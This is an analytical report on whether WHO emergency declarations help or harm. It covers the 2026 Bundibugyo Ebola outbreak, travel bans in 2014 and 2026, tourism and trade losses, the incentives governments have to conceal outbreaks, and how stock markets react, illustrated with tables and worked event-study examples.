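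On 3 June, Tedros said that responders were "still behind" but catching up (Global Issues, *‘We are catching up’*, 2026). A month after the declaration, they had 400 beds and four laboratories. But Rose Belizaire, who leads WHO's emergency response in Africa, rated the response "about three or four" out of ten compared with where it needed to be, in an interview (allAfrica, *Ebola in DR Congo*, 2026). She had found that local teams in Beni, one of the worst-hit areas, knew what to do but lacked staff and logistical support. Médecins Sans Frontières said that most treatment centers in Ituri were overwhelmed and that many patients arrived late in their illness (Xinhua, *One month into DR Congo Ebola outbreak, response strained by rising cases*, 2026).

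Testing capacity kept growing, and by 23 June eight laboratories could together run over 2,000 tests a day, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Ebola DRC update*. Global Issues' *WHO warns DR Congo Ebola outbreak is outpacing response* (2026) describes the situation in mid-July.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Treatment beds | Laboratories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 344 | 80 (Bunia only) | – | Global Issues |
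| Mid-June | over 780 | 400 | 4 | allAfrica |
| 23 June | 1,048 | over 500 | 8 | UNOG Newsroom |
| 16 July | 2,124 | over 800 | 16 | Global Issues |

The case count for 16 July is the one Xinhua reported, from the previous section's table.

Between mid-June and mid-July, the number of laboratories quadrupled and the number of beds doubled, while confirmed cases nearly tripled. That is a fast expansion in a war zone. Responders also had less time than in earlier epidemics, as deaths reached 250 in 37 days, compared with 78 days in West Africa and 130 in the Kivu epidemic. It is hard to say how much of the expansion was due to the PHEIC, because it came only two days after the DRC's own declaration.

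Contact tracing was harder to improve. By mid-July, responders were following up almost 80% of the contacts they had listed, but more than 80% of newly infected people had not been listed. About two-thirds of those who died never reached a health facility, so extra beds did not help them. WHO reports that weekly follow-up was still only 79–84% over the eight weeks to early December, below the target of 95%. It blames insecurity, lack of transport, poor phone coverage and fear, among other things. By 2 December the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths.

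Uganda did far better under the same declaration. It had only 20 cases by mid-July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that, as of the committee's August meeting, it had found no new cases since 16 July. Nigeria also stopped Ebola at 20 cases in 2014, and Siedner and colleagues credit its functioning, if limited, public health system. Both countries had the easier task of containing a few imported chains of infection, but the contrast suggests that local capacity and security matter much more than WHO's declaration.

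### Does research follow declarations?

Research funders have sometimes increased funding around the time of a PHEIC. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the Pandemic PACT tracker, a database of over 28,000 research awards made since 2020. New funding for mpox research rose from $6.3 million in 2021 to $185.8 million in 2023, and WHO declared the first mpox emergency in 2022. Ebola and the related Marburg virus caused several outbreaks in those years that WHO did not declare PHEICs, and the tracker shows no similar rise in funding for either. Funding for Marburg research was lowest in 2024, the year of Rwanda's first Marburg outbreak.

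The second mpox emergency, in force from August 2024 to September 2025, does not fit this pattern. New mpox funding in 2025 was only $11.8 million. Some awards may have started in late 2024, and others may not have reached the database by its December 2025 cutoff. Location could also explain the difference. Organizations in high-income countries provided 99.7% of the known funding in the tracker, and the first emergency involved many cases in Europe and North America, while the second centered on Central Africa.

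Funders also spend heavily on diseases without a declaration. Lassa fever, which has never been a PHEIC, received up to $269.6 million in 2022, more than mpox received in any year. All these yearly figures are rough because the tracker has amounts for only 76% of awards, and the yearly totals count the full value of an award toward every disease it covers.

Researchers working on Bundibugyo virus had a deadline of 25 August under the 100 Days Mission. Three vaccines were in development by early June. After the deadline, WHO's advisory group on which candidate vaccines to prioritize met four more times between 1 September and 2 November (WHO, 2026).

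## Do declarations provoke travel bans and cost trade and tourism?

WHO's 2014 Ebola declaration probably provoked some travel bans. Only two governments imposed excess barriers in the four and a half months before it, and another 42 did so afterwards. Nearly half of all the barriers came within about two weeks of the announcement. It is harder to tell whether these governments would have acted anyway a few weeks later. Declarations seem to explain less of countries' trade and tourism losses, because travelers also avoid outbreaks without one. South Korea lost $2.6 billion in tourism revenue during its 2015 MERS outbreak, which WHO never declared an international emergency.

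### Forty-four governments in 2014

Worsnop searched newspapers and government documents for the date on which each of 194 states restricted trade or travel over Ebola. WHO had advised against any general ban and had not recommended any border measures. Worsnop therefore counted visa restrictions, flight cancellations and demands for a certificate that a traveler was free of Ebola as excess barriers. By that definition, 44 states imposed barriers. WHO counted 47 but did not plan to publish the list. Another study found more than 50, partly because it covered a different period and included states that only quarantined travelers.

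Gambia and Bahrain acted before the declaration. Gambia told airlines on 10 April to cancel flights from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, lifted that order in May, then banned travelers from affected countries in September. Bahrain acted on 4 August, four days before the declaration. The first of the other 42 acted on 9 August, the day after it.

The split between two and 42 is weaker evidence than it looks, because less than a tenth of the Ebola cases recorded by the end of 2014 had occurred by 8 August. Governments reacting only to the size of the epidemic would also have imposed most of their barriers after that date. The clustering of barriers is stronger evidence, because nearly half of them, but only a small share of the cases, came in the two weeks after the declaration.

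Worsnop analyzed daily counts of states imposing barriers using a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that are usually zero but sometimes jump. With the number of cases held constant, 1.29 more states a day imposed barriers in the two weeks after the declaration than at other times, or about 18 more in total. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The numbers of cases and deaths had no significant relationship with new barriers. Governments stopped adding barriers about 90 days after the declaration, although the epidemic was still growing.

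Heavier media coverage was associated with more barriers. But when Worsnop controlled for coverage in a simpler count model, the number of barriers was still notably high in the two weeks after the declaration.

These tests establish that the barriers came in a burst, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it. The model has 305 days of data but only one declaration. Governments also watch each other, so a few early bans may have prompted others. Worsnop found some evidence of regional effects in 2014, which would fit such copying.

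### Did alarm cause both the declaration and the bans?

The main rival explanation is that WHO declared an emergency and governments closed their borders because both became alarmed at the same time, and that neither action caused the other.

Worsnop tested one version of this idea, in which rich countries, many of them large WHO donors, became frightened in early August, influenced WHO's decision and then imposed travel barriers themselves. This would have made rich countries especially likely to impose barriers in the two weeks after the declaration, but neither national income nor income per person predicted early barriers. Health spending, democracy and having imposed barriers during the H1N1 pandemic did not predict them either. The only significant factor was being in Africa.

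This result is good evidence against the donor explanation, but not against a more general alarm. African governments had the most reason to fear imported cases, so their prominence among the early movers is what we would expect if they were reacting to the virus itself. Worsnop suggests instead that the declaration may have persuaded African governments already considering a ban to go ahead, and both explanations could be true.

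The exact dates are limited evidence of what triggered the bans. Bahrain was the only state to impose barriers between the return of the two infected Americans and the declaration, which suggests that their return did not trigger the burst. But governments may need several days to agree on a ban and publish it, so a ban dated 9 August could be a delayed response to earlier news. Interviews with the officials who wrote the bans would help to settle this, and Worsnop calls for such research.

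On 18 September 2014, the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security, two days after the United States promised troops. Both announcements came during a lull in new barriers, so a grave statement from a powerful body was not enough to produce a burst. It is unlikely that every government inclined to act had already done so, because a second wave came in the week of 12 October, the only one of the other 43 weeks to stand out in Worsnop's tests. That wave came just after a nurse in Texas caught Ebola from a patient and US airports began screening passengers, so frightening events can evidently lead to bans without a new declaration.

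COVID-19 is a stronger counterexample, because most of WHO's members had already adopted some kind of travel measure when it declared that emergency.

The 2014 declaration most likely brought many bans forward and caused some that would not otherwise have happened. The harm it did depends on how many bans were of each kind. If a government acted in August, the declaration added two months to its ban if it would otherwise have acted in October, but was responsible for the whole ban if it would never have acted. Worsnop's argument concerns when states impose barriers, so it does not establish these proportions. It does put a rough ceiling on the immediate effect, because even if the declaration caused every barrier in the two weeks that followed, it changed the behavior of only about one in ten states.

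### Why governments ignore the advice

WHO's declarations could provoke travel bans even though they usually come with advice against such bans. Worsnop's explanation is that the advice solves only the coordination problem, by helping governments that want to cooperate but don't know how. That help may be one reason why 150 states imposed no barriers in 2014.

Cooperation remains a problem because other governments know what WHO wants but face voters who want protection now. Worsnop's earlier research on H1N1 found that governments were more likely to impose barriers if they expected a backlash for not "doing something". A ban lets them say they tried to stop the virus, even if it gets in anyway.

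A declaration can make this cover more valuable, because voters take it as a sign that the threat is serious. It does not make a ban any riskier for the government that imposes it. The 2005 rules allowed WHO to publicize which states had exceeded its advice, but WHO, which depends on those states for money and cooperation, did not use this power in 2009 or 2014. Other governments also did little. The United States warned countries to drop their bans on American pork in 2009, but Worsnop found no evidence that it punished any that refused.

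The H1N1 pandemic fits this account. Forty-seven states imposed trade or travel barriers against affected countries, most of them soon after WHO declared an emergency. But WHO declared it very soon after the first reported cases, so governments could have been responding to either the cases or the declaration. The number of states was almost the same as in 2014, although H1N1 killed a far smaller share of the people it infected. The deadliness of a disease therefore doesn't seem to determine how many governments ignore WHO's advice.

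Governments also imposed stricter measures than international rules allowed long before PHEICs existed. In 1965, 33 countries did so over cholera in Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Uzbekistan. Some demanded vaccination certificates, while others banned food imports or refused entry to travelers. News of an outbreak has long been enough to provoke barriers, so a declaration can at most add to an existing tendency.

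### The bans of 2026

When WHO declared the Bundibugyo epidemic an emergency on 17 May 2026, it said states should keep their borders open. It said travel and trade restrictions come from fear and have no basis in science. It also warned that they push people toward unmonitored border crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to move staff and supplies.

The United States announced an entry ban the next day, according to Scientific American (2026). Reuters listed other governments' measures in two versions, one in the Sunday Times' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) on 1 June and the other in Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) on 14 July. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting to curb Ebola* (2026) covers some of the later measures.

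| Date in 2026 | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | The United States bans visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan for 30 days | Scientific American |
| 19 May | Jordan suspends entry from the DRC and Uganda; Bahrain suspends entry for foreigners arriving from these countries and South Sudan | Sunday Times |
| 22 May | The United States extends its ban to green card holders who have recently been in the three countries | Sunday Times |
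| 26 May | Canada announces a 90-day ban on residents of the three countries, and the Bahamas a 30-day ban | Sunday Times |
| 27 May | Thailand begins to quarantine arrivals from the DRC and Uganda for at least 21 days | Sunday Times |
| 13 July | The United States stops its own citizens in the DRC from flying home commercially until they have spent 21 days in a third country | Reuters |
| 23 October | Uganda announces a ban on transit by travelers who have been in the DRC | Xinhua |

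In total, 15 countries had imposed some form of travel restriction by 28 May, according to Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, quoted in *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026). That is fairly close to the pace of 2014, when about 20 states acted within two weeks, although the two counts may use different definitions.

Reuters wrote that WHO's decision "has prompted" governments to act, but the timing cannot establish this because governments could also have been responding to the outbreak itself. The DRC and Uganda had already confirmed cases, at least six Americans had probably been exposed to the virus, and one who appeared to be infected had been flown to Germany. The 2014 outbreak was public for more than four months before the declaration, so a researcher could see how governments behaved without one, but in 2026 that period lasted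 only two days.

The 2026 bans are more useful as evidence about motives. The United States, Canada, Bahrain and the Bahamas all included South Sudan, which had recorded no cases by 28 May. Its inclusion suggests that these governments wanted a wide safety margin more than a response to known infections, although South Sudan borders the DRC and WHO considered such neighbors to be at high risk.

The European Union had the same information as the United States and reached the opposite conclusion. Its Health Security Committee decided on 22 May that even entry screening was unnecessary. On 9 June, the American government urged European countries to adopt travel restrictions to protect the soccer World Cup, and the European Commission replied that it saw no evidence they were needed. Different political pressures at home seem to explain this difference better than different information about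 risk, as Worsnop's account would predict. The difference would be hard to explain if declarations worked only by informing governments about risk.

As in 2014, the number of bans did not rise with the number of cases. Reuters listed five countries with entry bans on 1 June and added none in its July version, while confirmed cases rose from 134 (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026) to more than 2,000. Both lists are incomplete, however. They omit Rwanda, which refused entry to foreigners who had been in the DRC in the previous 30 days, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and the United Arab Emirates, which The Standard's *Uganda slams unfair Ebola air travel restrictions* names among the countries with bans.

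Uganda both suffered from restrictions and imposed them. In late May it suspended direct flights to and from the DRC and halted bus and boat crossings for four weeks, but let freight through, according to Al Jazeera's *Ebola outbreak* (2026). Its October transit ban came five months after the declaration, and the more immediate cause was that two travelers who had passed through Uganda tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria. Uganda knew or suspected that both had been in the DRC. These cases show that the risk of importing Ebola was real, even if WHO was right that bans are a poor way to reduce it.

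A few bans can do wide damage because airlines operate across many countries. KLM canceled its flights to and from Entebbe, the airport near Kampala, on 29 May. The Netherlands had not banned travelers from Uganda, but other countries' rules applied to anyone who had recently passed through Entebbe, including KLM's crews. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to change its rosters, because crew members who had been in Uganda or the DRC could not enter the United States for 21 days.

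### Losses with and without a declaration

The SARS epidemic of 2003 can show what an outbreak costs without a declaration, because the PHEIC did not exist yet. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, collect estimates of the damage. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, and visits to popular attractions in Beijing also fell by 80%. Total tourist arrivals dropped by 30% in April and May. The epidemic cost the world economy an estimated $40 billion.

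SARS shows that a country can suffer enormous losses without a PHEIC. But researchers list WHO's own travel restrictions among the causes of the fall in tourism, so the losses might have been smaller if WHO had made no announcements.

MERS in South Korea is a better comparison. According to Yang (2024), in *From isolation to revival*, the outbreak began in May 2015, infected 186 people and killed 36. South Korea had 2.1 million fewer visitors, or about 11,000 for each person infected, even without a declaration or foreign barriers. Yang reports $2.6 billion in lost tourism revenue and lists losses of $542 million in accommodation, $359 million in catering and $106 million in transport, some of which may already be counted in the $2.6 billion.

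Yang also compares tourism revenue in several affected countries with the year before.

| Country and year | Outbreak | PHEIC? | Change in tourism revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2009 | H1N1 influenza | Yes | −14.8% |
| United States, 2009 | H1N1 influenza | Yes | −11.4% |
| Sierra Leone, 2014 | Ebola | Yes, from August | −47.0% |
| South Korea, 2015 | MERS | No | −16.4% |

South Korea lost a slightly larger share of its tourism revenue without a declaration than Mexico did with one, so an analyst cannot attribute all of a declared country's loss to WHO's announcement. The comparison does not show that declarations are harmless, since the diseases and countries were very different.

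Yang attributes a $2.8 billion loss in Mexican tourism in 2009 to travel restrictions and trade embargoes, but the world was also in a deep recession. Some of the fall in the table would have happened without influenza, in both Mexico and the United States. Yang also lists a 26% fall in Mexico's exports in the first quarter of 2009. H1N1 cannot explain that fall because the quarter ended before anyone had detected the outbreak.

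The pork trade is a clearer case of unnecessary loss, because people do not catch H1N1 by eating pork. Mexico's exports of chilled and fresh pork to Japan fell by over 60%, according to Lencucha and Bandara, and by the end of the year the country had a pork trade deficit of $27 million, though that figure measures the gap between imports and exports, not lost sales. Seventeen countries also restricted American pork, and China kept its ban until mid-December. Yang blames unwarranted fears based on "inappropriate designations", presumably the name "swine flu". If so, the name may have harmed pig farmers more than the emergency declaration did.

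The cost of the bans in West Africa is hard to separate from that of the epidemic. Sierra Leone's goods exports fell by 19% in 2014 and Liberia's by almost 55%, while Guinea's rose by 10% before falling by 14% in 2015. All three countries were under the same declaration, so something else must account for much of the difference. Yang writes that travel bans and flight suspensions cut the region off from its trading partners for about six months, until the end of August 2014. But Worsnop counted almost no barriers imposed by foreign governments before August, so most of the early disruption must have come from the disease, from measures within the region, or from companies and travelers acting on their own.

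Private decisions also explain why the damage spread so far. Tourism fell steeply across Africa after news of the Ebola epidemic spread worldwide, according to a World Travel and Tourism Council report that Lencucha and Bandara cite. Kenya, on the other side of the continent, lost visitors who said they stayed away because they feared Ebola. Because these tourists made that choice without a ban, much of the loss would have remained even if every government had followed WHO's advice.

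WHO's advice may also reduce travel. In its recommendations of 22 May 2026, WHO opposed flight suspensions and entry bans but also asked states to discourage travel to areas where the virus has been detected. This is sensible for Ituri, but a tourist who reads a warning about part of Uganda may avoid the whole country.

Travel restrictions can outlast the outbreak. Uganda's health ministry declared the country free of Ebola in the first week of August 2026, when The Observer's *Uganda is officially Ebola-free* (2026) discussed whether tourism would recover. WHO and Africa CDC recognized the end of the outbreak on 27 August. Eight weeks later, the United States and Canada were still enforcing restrictions on travelers linked to Uganda, according to The Independent Uganda's *Ebola or Politics?* (2026). The epidemic in a neighboring country may explain part of the delay, but keeping restrictions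 after a country has stopped its own outbreak also reduces the reward for stopping it.

### The temptation to hide an outbreak

A government that discovers an outbreak has to report it before it knows how others will react. Other governments may agree that travel bans are harmful, but they cannot credibly promise not to impose them. Lencucha and Bandara argue that withholding information can therefore be a rational response to the risks of sharing it, and not just a sign of incompetence or bad faith.

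An invented example shows how travel bans can affect whether a government reports an outbreak. Suppose that reporting would cost the country $100 million in trade and tourism but bring $10 million in help, for a net cost of $90 million. If the government hides the outbreak, there is a 50% chance that it dies out unnoticed and costs nothing. Otherwise the country loses the same $100 million, plus $50 million because the response starts late. The expected cost of hiding it is $75 million, which is less than the cost of reporting. If other countries reacted more mildly and the trade and tourism loss were only $40 million, reporting would be cheaper, with a net cost of $30 million against an expected $45 million for hiding the outbreak.

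This calculation depends heavily on the chance that an outbreak dies out by itself. Before 2014, most experts thought of Ebola as a disease of remote forests whose outbreaks tended to burn out, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017). A government that shared this belief would have overestimated its chances of escaping notice.

Governments sometimes withhold bad news. The three worst-affected West African countries underreported the extent of their Ebola outbreaks for months, according to Lencucha and Bandara. Critics accused Tanzania of hiding information about Ebola in 2019, which its government denied. Governments may also face pressure from neighbors that depend on tourism, which could lose visitors even if they have no cases themselves.

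Administrative problems, as well as fear of losses, can delay outbreak reports. Guinea struggled to collect accurate figures and pass them up through its government. During the SARS epidemic, Chinese officials reportedly lost three days because nobody with permission to open a "top secret" report was available. Milder reactions from abroad would not have solved either problem.

WHO thanked the DRC and Uganda for reporting openly in 2026, but Ugandan officials soon complained about how other countries had responded. Diana Atwine, the health ministry's permanent secretary, said that blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", The Standard reported. Tedros made a similar argument in Kampala on 8 June, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), and Kaseya repeated it in July, in Africanews' *Africa CDC urges US to lift Uganda Ebola travel restrictions*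 (2026). All three had an interest in ending the bans, and Uganda kept reporting cases while the bans were in force. If bans do discourage reporting, the effect would more likely appear in the next country to find a suspicious case, where it would be very hard to observe.

The expected losses can also make WHO hesitate to declare an emergency. In March 2014, its officials recommended treating the Guinean outbreak as an internal grade 2 emergency. Honigsbaum points out that this allowed WHO to send more help without alarming international business or Guinea's trading partners. In June, Keiji Fukuda, a WHO assistant director-general, warned Margaret Chan that treating Ebola as an international emergency "could be seen as a hostile act" and might harm cooperation with the affected countries. Sylvie Briand, who ran WHO's department for epidemic diseases, considered a declaration a last resort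 and wrote to a colleague that the recommendations accompanying a PHEIC "risk hurting the country without helping public health".

Honigsbaum does not think these worries fully explain the delay. By 2014, experts had come to see Ebola less as a global threat than as a neglected tropical disease that basic hygiene and a quick visit from specialists could contain. The two explanations are compatible, because a declaration seems to offer little benefit for its economic cost if officials expect the outbreak to end soon.

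Worsnop's results suggest that Briand and Fukuda were right to expect a declaration to hurt the affected countries. But delaying the declaration until August only postponed the bans to a time when Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone faced a much larger epidemic and needed flights and supplies even more.

The same concern returned during the Kivu epidemic. In June 2019, the Emergency Committee decided against recommending a declaration and repeated its advice against travel and trade restrictions, according to the transcript of WHO's *Emergency Committee press conference* (2019). Lencucha and Bandara write that WHO defended its delay that year partly by citing the harm a declaration could do to trade and the economy.

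## How do stock markets react to emergency announcements?

Share prices have mostly not dropped when WHO has declared an emergency, which suggests that investors don't share WHO officials' fear that declarations hurt economies. Of the six emergencies WHO declared between April 2009 and January 2020, only COVID-19 was followed by a significant fall in shares over the next 30 days. Even then, American shares first rose to a record high and crashed only once the virus was spreading in Europe. Shares also fell steeply around 11 March 2020, when Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic, but oil prices, travel bans and central banks were moving markets in the same week, so the effect of his statement is nearly impossible to measure.

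### How an event study works

Researchers usually measure how stock markets react to an announcement with an event study, which compares share prices around the announcement with an estimate of how they would otherwise have moved. *The COVID-19 Outbreak and Affected Countries Stock Markets Response* (Liu, Manzoor and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual steps for 21 stock indices (averages of the share prices in a market).

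The researcher first chooses an estimation window, a stretch of trading before the event. Liu and colleagues used 90 trading days. These days show how an index normally moves with a benchmark, such as a world index:

expected return = α + β × benchmark return

Here α is the index's usual daily gain when the benchmark stands still, and β is how strongly the index follows the benchmark. Take an invented index with an α of 0.02% and a β of 0.8. On a day when the world index rises by 0.1%, this index should also rise by 0.1% (0.02% + 0.08%). If it falls by 0.9% instead, the abnormal return is −1.0%:

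abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Prices may take several days to adjust to news, so researchers add up the abnormal returns over an event window. If the abnormal returns on three successive days are −1.0%, −0.5% and +0.3%, the cumulative abnormal return is −1.2%.

The last step is to test for significance, that is, whether chance could easily produce a fall of that size. Suppose the index's unexplained daily moves had a standard deviation of 0.4% in the estimation window. The first day's −1.0% is 2.5 times that, which passes the usual threshold of about two. Over longer windows, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. For three days it is about 0.7%, and −1.2% is only 1.7 times that, so the announcement's effect is significant over one day but not over three.

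Over 30 days, the test would detect only a fall of more than 4% in this index, and many real indices are noisier. A study could therefore find "no significant reaction" over a month even if the market fell enough to matter to investors.

International emergencies can also move the benchmark. If the announcement itself lowers the world index by 1%, the model predicts a 0.78% fall in the national index. The actual fall of 0.9% then produces an abnormal return of only −0.12%, which leaves out most of the reaction. EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events* warns that shocks to a whole market need different treatment from news about one company. A researcher can instead use the index's own past average as the expected return, but the abnormal return then includes everything else that moved world markets that day.

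### Announcements that investors expect

Stock prices can barely move on the day of an important announcement, because investors have already traded on what they expected. Suppose investors believe that a declaration would make an index worth 1% less, and that there is an 80% chance of one. They will already have sold shares until the index is 0.8% lower. When WHO makes the declaration, the index falls by only another 0.2%, which an event study would probably miss. If WHO doesn't make one, the index should rise by 0.8%. Researchers could therefore learn as much about investors' views from meetings at which a committee declined to recommend a declaration, such as the three during the Kivu epidemic, as from the declarations themselves.

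In *Dangerous infectious diseases*, a study of drug companies, Donadelli, Kizys and Riedel (2017) used only the WHO outbreak updates that reported a disease's first spread to a new country. They left out routine updates because investors might already have priced them in.

Sometimes, though, prices respond to old news. Donadelli and colleagues describe an earlier case study of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company linked to a breakthrough in cancer research. Its share price reacted more strongly to a report in the popular press than to the original announcement in the journal *Nature* five months before. Common knowledge may explain this, since an investor may buy a share expecting other readers to buy it too. But a case study of one small company is weak evidence for how whole markets behave.

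### Six declarations compared

The most direct evidence comes from *This time is indeed different*, in which Schell, Wang and Huynh (2020) compared 26 stock indices around all six declarations from H1N1 to COVID-19. They found no consistent pattern. Over a 30-day window, only COVID-19 had a significant negative effect, and they infer that the other five events had little global economic impact.

The legal status was the same in all six cases, so if the word "emergency" were enough to frighten investors, markets should have reacted every time. The lack of a consistent reaction is good evidence against a large, automatic fall, but weaker evidence against a small one, because a 30-day test can miss a drop of several percent.

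The test may be especially weak for H1N1. The study's data begin in April 2008, a year before the first declaration, presumably to allow for an estimation window. That year included the worst of the financial crisis, when share prices swung so much that only a very large reaction to influenza would have stood out.

The COVID-19 result may reflect six weeks of a growing pandemic, not just the emergency declaration. Schell and colleagues used a 30-day window starting on 30 January 2020, when the emergency was declared. If they counted trading days, as event studies normally do, the window ends on about 12 March, the last day of their data, and includes Italy's lockdown and much of the worldwide crash.

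Stock prices also reflect little of the economic damage in the places that suffer most. Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and the DRC have tiny stock markets or none, so an outbreak can devastate their economies without moving any index that researchers are likely to study.

No comparable study seems to exist for the three declarations since January 2020, two over mpox and one over Bundibugyo virus. The latest, over Bundibugyo, would be useful to study because Tedros made it before any committee had met, which gave investors less warning than usual. But he made it on Sunday 17 May 2026, and most markets could not react until Monday, when the United States announced its entry ban. Daily prices would therefore not separate the effect of the declaration from that of the ban.

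### A record high after the alarm

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 3% in the 20 days after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency and reached a record high on 19 February 2020. The economist Robert Shiller asked why investors would value shares so highly just after the announcement of "a possible global tragedy".

Davis, Liu and Sheng (2021), in *Stock Prices and Economic Activity in the Time of Coronavirus*, argue that most investors did not see the virus as a major economic risk, and that this was reasonable at the time. None of the five earlier declarations had led to a crash, and none of the outbreaks had turned out to justify one. Researchers had also checked how newspapers explained every daily move of more than 2.5% in the American market since 1900. Newspapers attributed none of the moves before 2020 to a pandemic, although the influenza of 1918–1919 caused excess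 deaths in the United States at about three times the rate of COVID-19. Davis and colleagues did a similar check for China and Hong Kong from 1990 and found no such move there either, even during SARS.

The 3% rise in shares suggests that the declaration was a weak signal to investors, who had never seen a WHO-declared emergency become a stock market crisis. The declaration may still have had an effect, since shares might have risen more without it.

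Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that markets reacted little to WHO's declaration. They dated the shock to 20 January, when a senior Chinese expert said that the virus could pass between people. In the first seven trading days, several Asian indices had significant negative abnormal returns, including those of Hong Kong, Japan, Malaysia and Thailand. The next seven trading days included the declaration in most markets, yet the only significant fall they describe for that period was 2.1% in Abu Dhabi. But they measured returns against a world index, so a fall that all countries shared would not show up.

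Shanghai's stock exchange closed for the New Year holiday on 24 January and reopened on 3 February, when shares fell by about 8%. The declaration came during the break, but investors were also reacting to everything else that had happened since 23 January, including the first full week of Wuhan's lockdown. A study using daily data might therefore wrongly attribute the whole fall to the declaration. Liu and colleagues found significant positive returns in Shanghai and Shenzhen soon afterwards.

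A country's experience of SARS seems to have affected its stock market's reaction to COVID-19 more than WHO's emergency declaration did. Economics Observatory's *What do we learn from SARS-CoV-1 to SARS-CoV-2* describes research led by Hong Ru, which found that markets reacted faster and more strongly in late January 2020 in countries that had suffered from SARS in 2003. Elsewhere, shares began to fall sharply only in late February, after severe outbreaks in South Korea and Italy. Investors in both groups of countries had heard the same declaration, but it evidently did not persuade those without experience of SARS to take the new virus as seriously as those who remembered SARS.

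*Stock market reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ji, Bu and colleagues, 2022) also reports a sharp drop on 24 February, the day after Italy quarantined nearly 50,000 people in 11 northern towns. Other parts of the study need caution. It dates Italy's national lockdown to 30 January, the day of WHO's declaration, but Italy did not lock down nationally until March. It also uses the Dow Jones Industrial Average as both the benchmark and one of the indices under study, which would make that index's abnormal return zero by construction.

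### SARS, Zika and careless comparisons

SARS hurt some shares although no PHEIC was declared. Liu and colleagues cite a study of eight markets, including Canada, Hong Kong and Singapore, which found that SARS affected share prices only in China and Vietnam. They also cite a study that found steep falls in the share prices of seven listed hotel companies in Taiwan. The two findings are consistent because a country's main index averages hotels with banks, factories and telephone companies, so tourism losses from an outbreak can ruin a few firms and barely move the index.

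The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared the two coronavirus outbreaks in *Covid-19 and SARS* (2020). After removing the part of each country's returns that global share prices could explain, it found that Chinese shares lost more than 5% within ten trading days of the news of COVID-19, but took about 20 trading days to lose as much during SARS. *Covid-19 and SARS* suggests that the Chinese government's more forceful response in 2020 may have alerted investors sooner. It also notes that SARS coincided with the approach of the Iraq war in March 2003, which affected markets too.

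Liu and colleagues cite a study of market returns in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico on the day after each of several shocks during the Zika outbreak. Returns averaged −0.90% and ranged from −4.87% to +0.90%, with large losses only in Brazil. We would expect this if investors were reacting to the disease rather than to a declaration that applied worldwide, because Brazil was the center of the outbreak.

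Some figures come from before-and-after comparisons that don't estimate the expected return. According to *Pandemic or panic*, a study of Chinese shares, an index of Brazilian shares fell by about 3% when Zika spread in 2016, then gained 35.4% in three months. Zika is not a plausible cause of the gain. Brazil's Congress was impeaching President Dilma Rousseff that spring, which mattered far more to investors.

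The same study lists a 7% fall in world shares in one month of 2018 alongside the spread of Ebola in the Congo, and Ji and colleagues attribute a similar fall to the virus. This is hard to believe, because WHO did not declare the Kivu epidemic an emergency until July 2019, and the trade dispute between the United States and China and rising American interest rates are both much more likely causes than a local outbreak in Central Africa.

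### Can disease news raise share prices?

An outbreak may benefit companies that sell vaccines or medicines. Donadelli and colleagues tested this with 102 drug companies on American exchanges and 146 pieces of news about SARS, H1N1, polio and Ebola from 2003 to 2014. The news included WHO statements, first cases in new countries, vaccine approvals and government orders. On days with such news, the researchers' portfolios of drug shares and a comparison index gained between 0.18% and 0.39%. Over that day and the next six, a portfolio of the ten smallest companies gained 0.82%, compared with 0.49% for a portfolio of all the companies weighted by size.

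They interpret the gains as irrational optimism. Small companies can rarely afford to develop a vaccine, so investors had the least reason to bid up their shares.

But the largest one-day gain, 0.39%, was in an index of information technology companies, which do not sell vaccines. Donadelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimism spread to other industries. A simpler explanation is that the whole market was rising. About 50 of the news items reported first cases of H1N1 in new countries in 2009, when American shares were recovering from the financial crisis. The regression controls for recent returns, the day of the week and a measure of market fear, but not for how the whole market moved that day.

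Their separate event study does take the wider market into account, and its results are weaker. It uses only 33 of the 146 news items, because the others fell too close together. It still finds gains for small companies and for a portfolio that gives every company equal weight, but less evidence of gains for the largest companies.

These results provide little evidence about emergency declarations because WHO made only three in the period, over H1N1, polio and Ebola. The study wrongly counts SARS as a fourth. *The press releases of the World Health Organization regarding pandemics* extends the evidence to COVID-19 and also finds that WHO's announcements measurably affected shares in a sample of 60 drug companies. It too combines declarations with other announcements, so it cannot isolate the effect of a PHEIC.

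### The week of 11 March 2020

Several researchers have used event studies to measure how markets reacted when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. *Market reaction to the COVID-19 pandemic* covers emerging and developed markets over windows of 10 to 60 days. Research Outreach describes a study of 80 indices, part of which centers on the week of the announcement. Shares fell around this time, but other events within a few days make it hard to attribute the fall to the announcement.

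| Date in March 2020 | Other news | S&P 500 that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Oil prices fall by about a quarter after Saudi Arabia starts a price war with Russia; Italy announces a national lockdown | −7.6% |
| 10 March | The White House discusses tax cuts to support the economy | +4.9% |
| 11 March | The Bank of England cuts interest rates by half a percentage point; after American markets close, President Trump announces a ban on travel from most of Europe | −4.9% |
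| 12 March | The European Central Bank expands its bond purchases but leaves interest rates unchanged; the US Federal Reserve offers banks $1.5 trillion in short-term loans | −9.5% |
| 13 March | Trump declares a national emergency | +9.3% |
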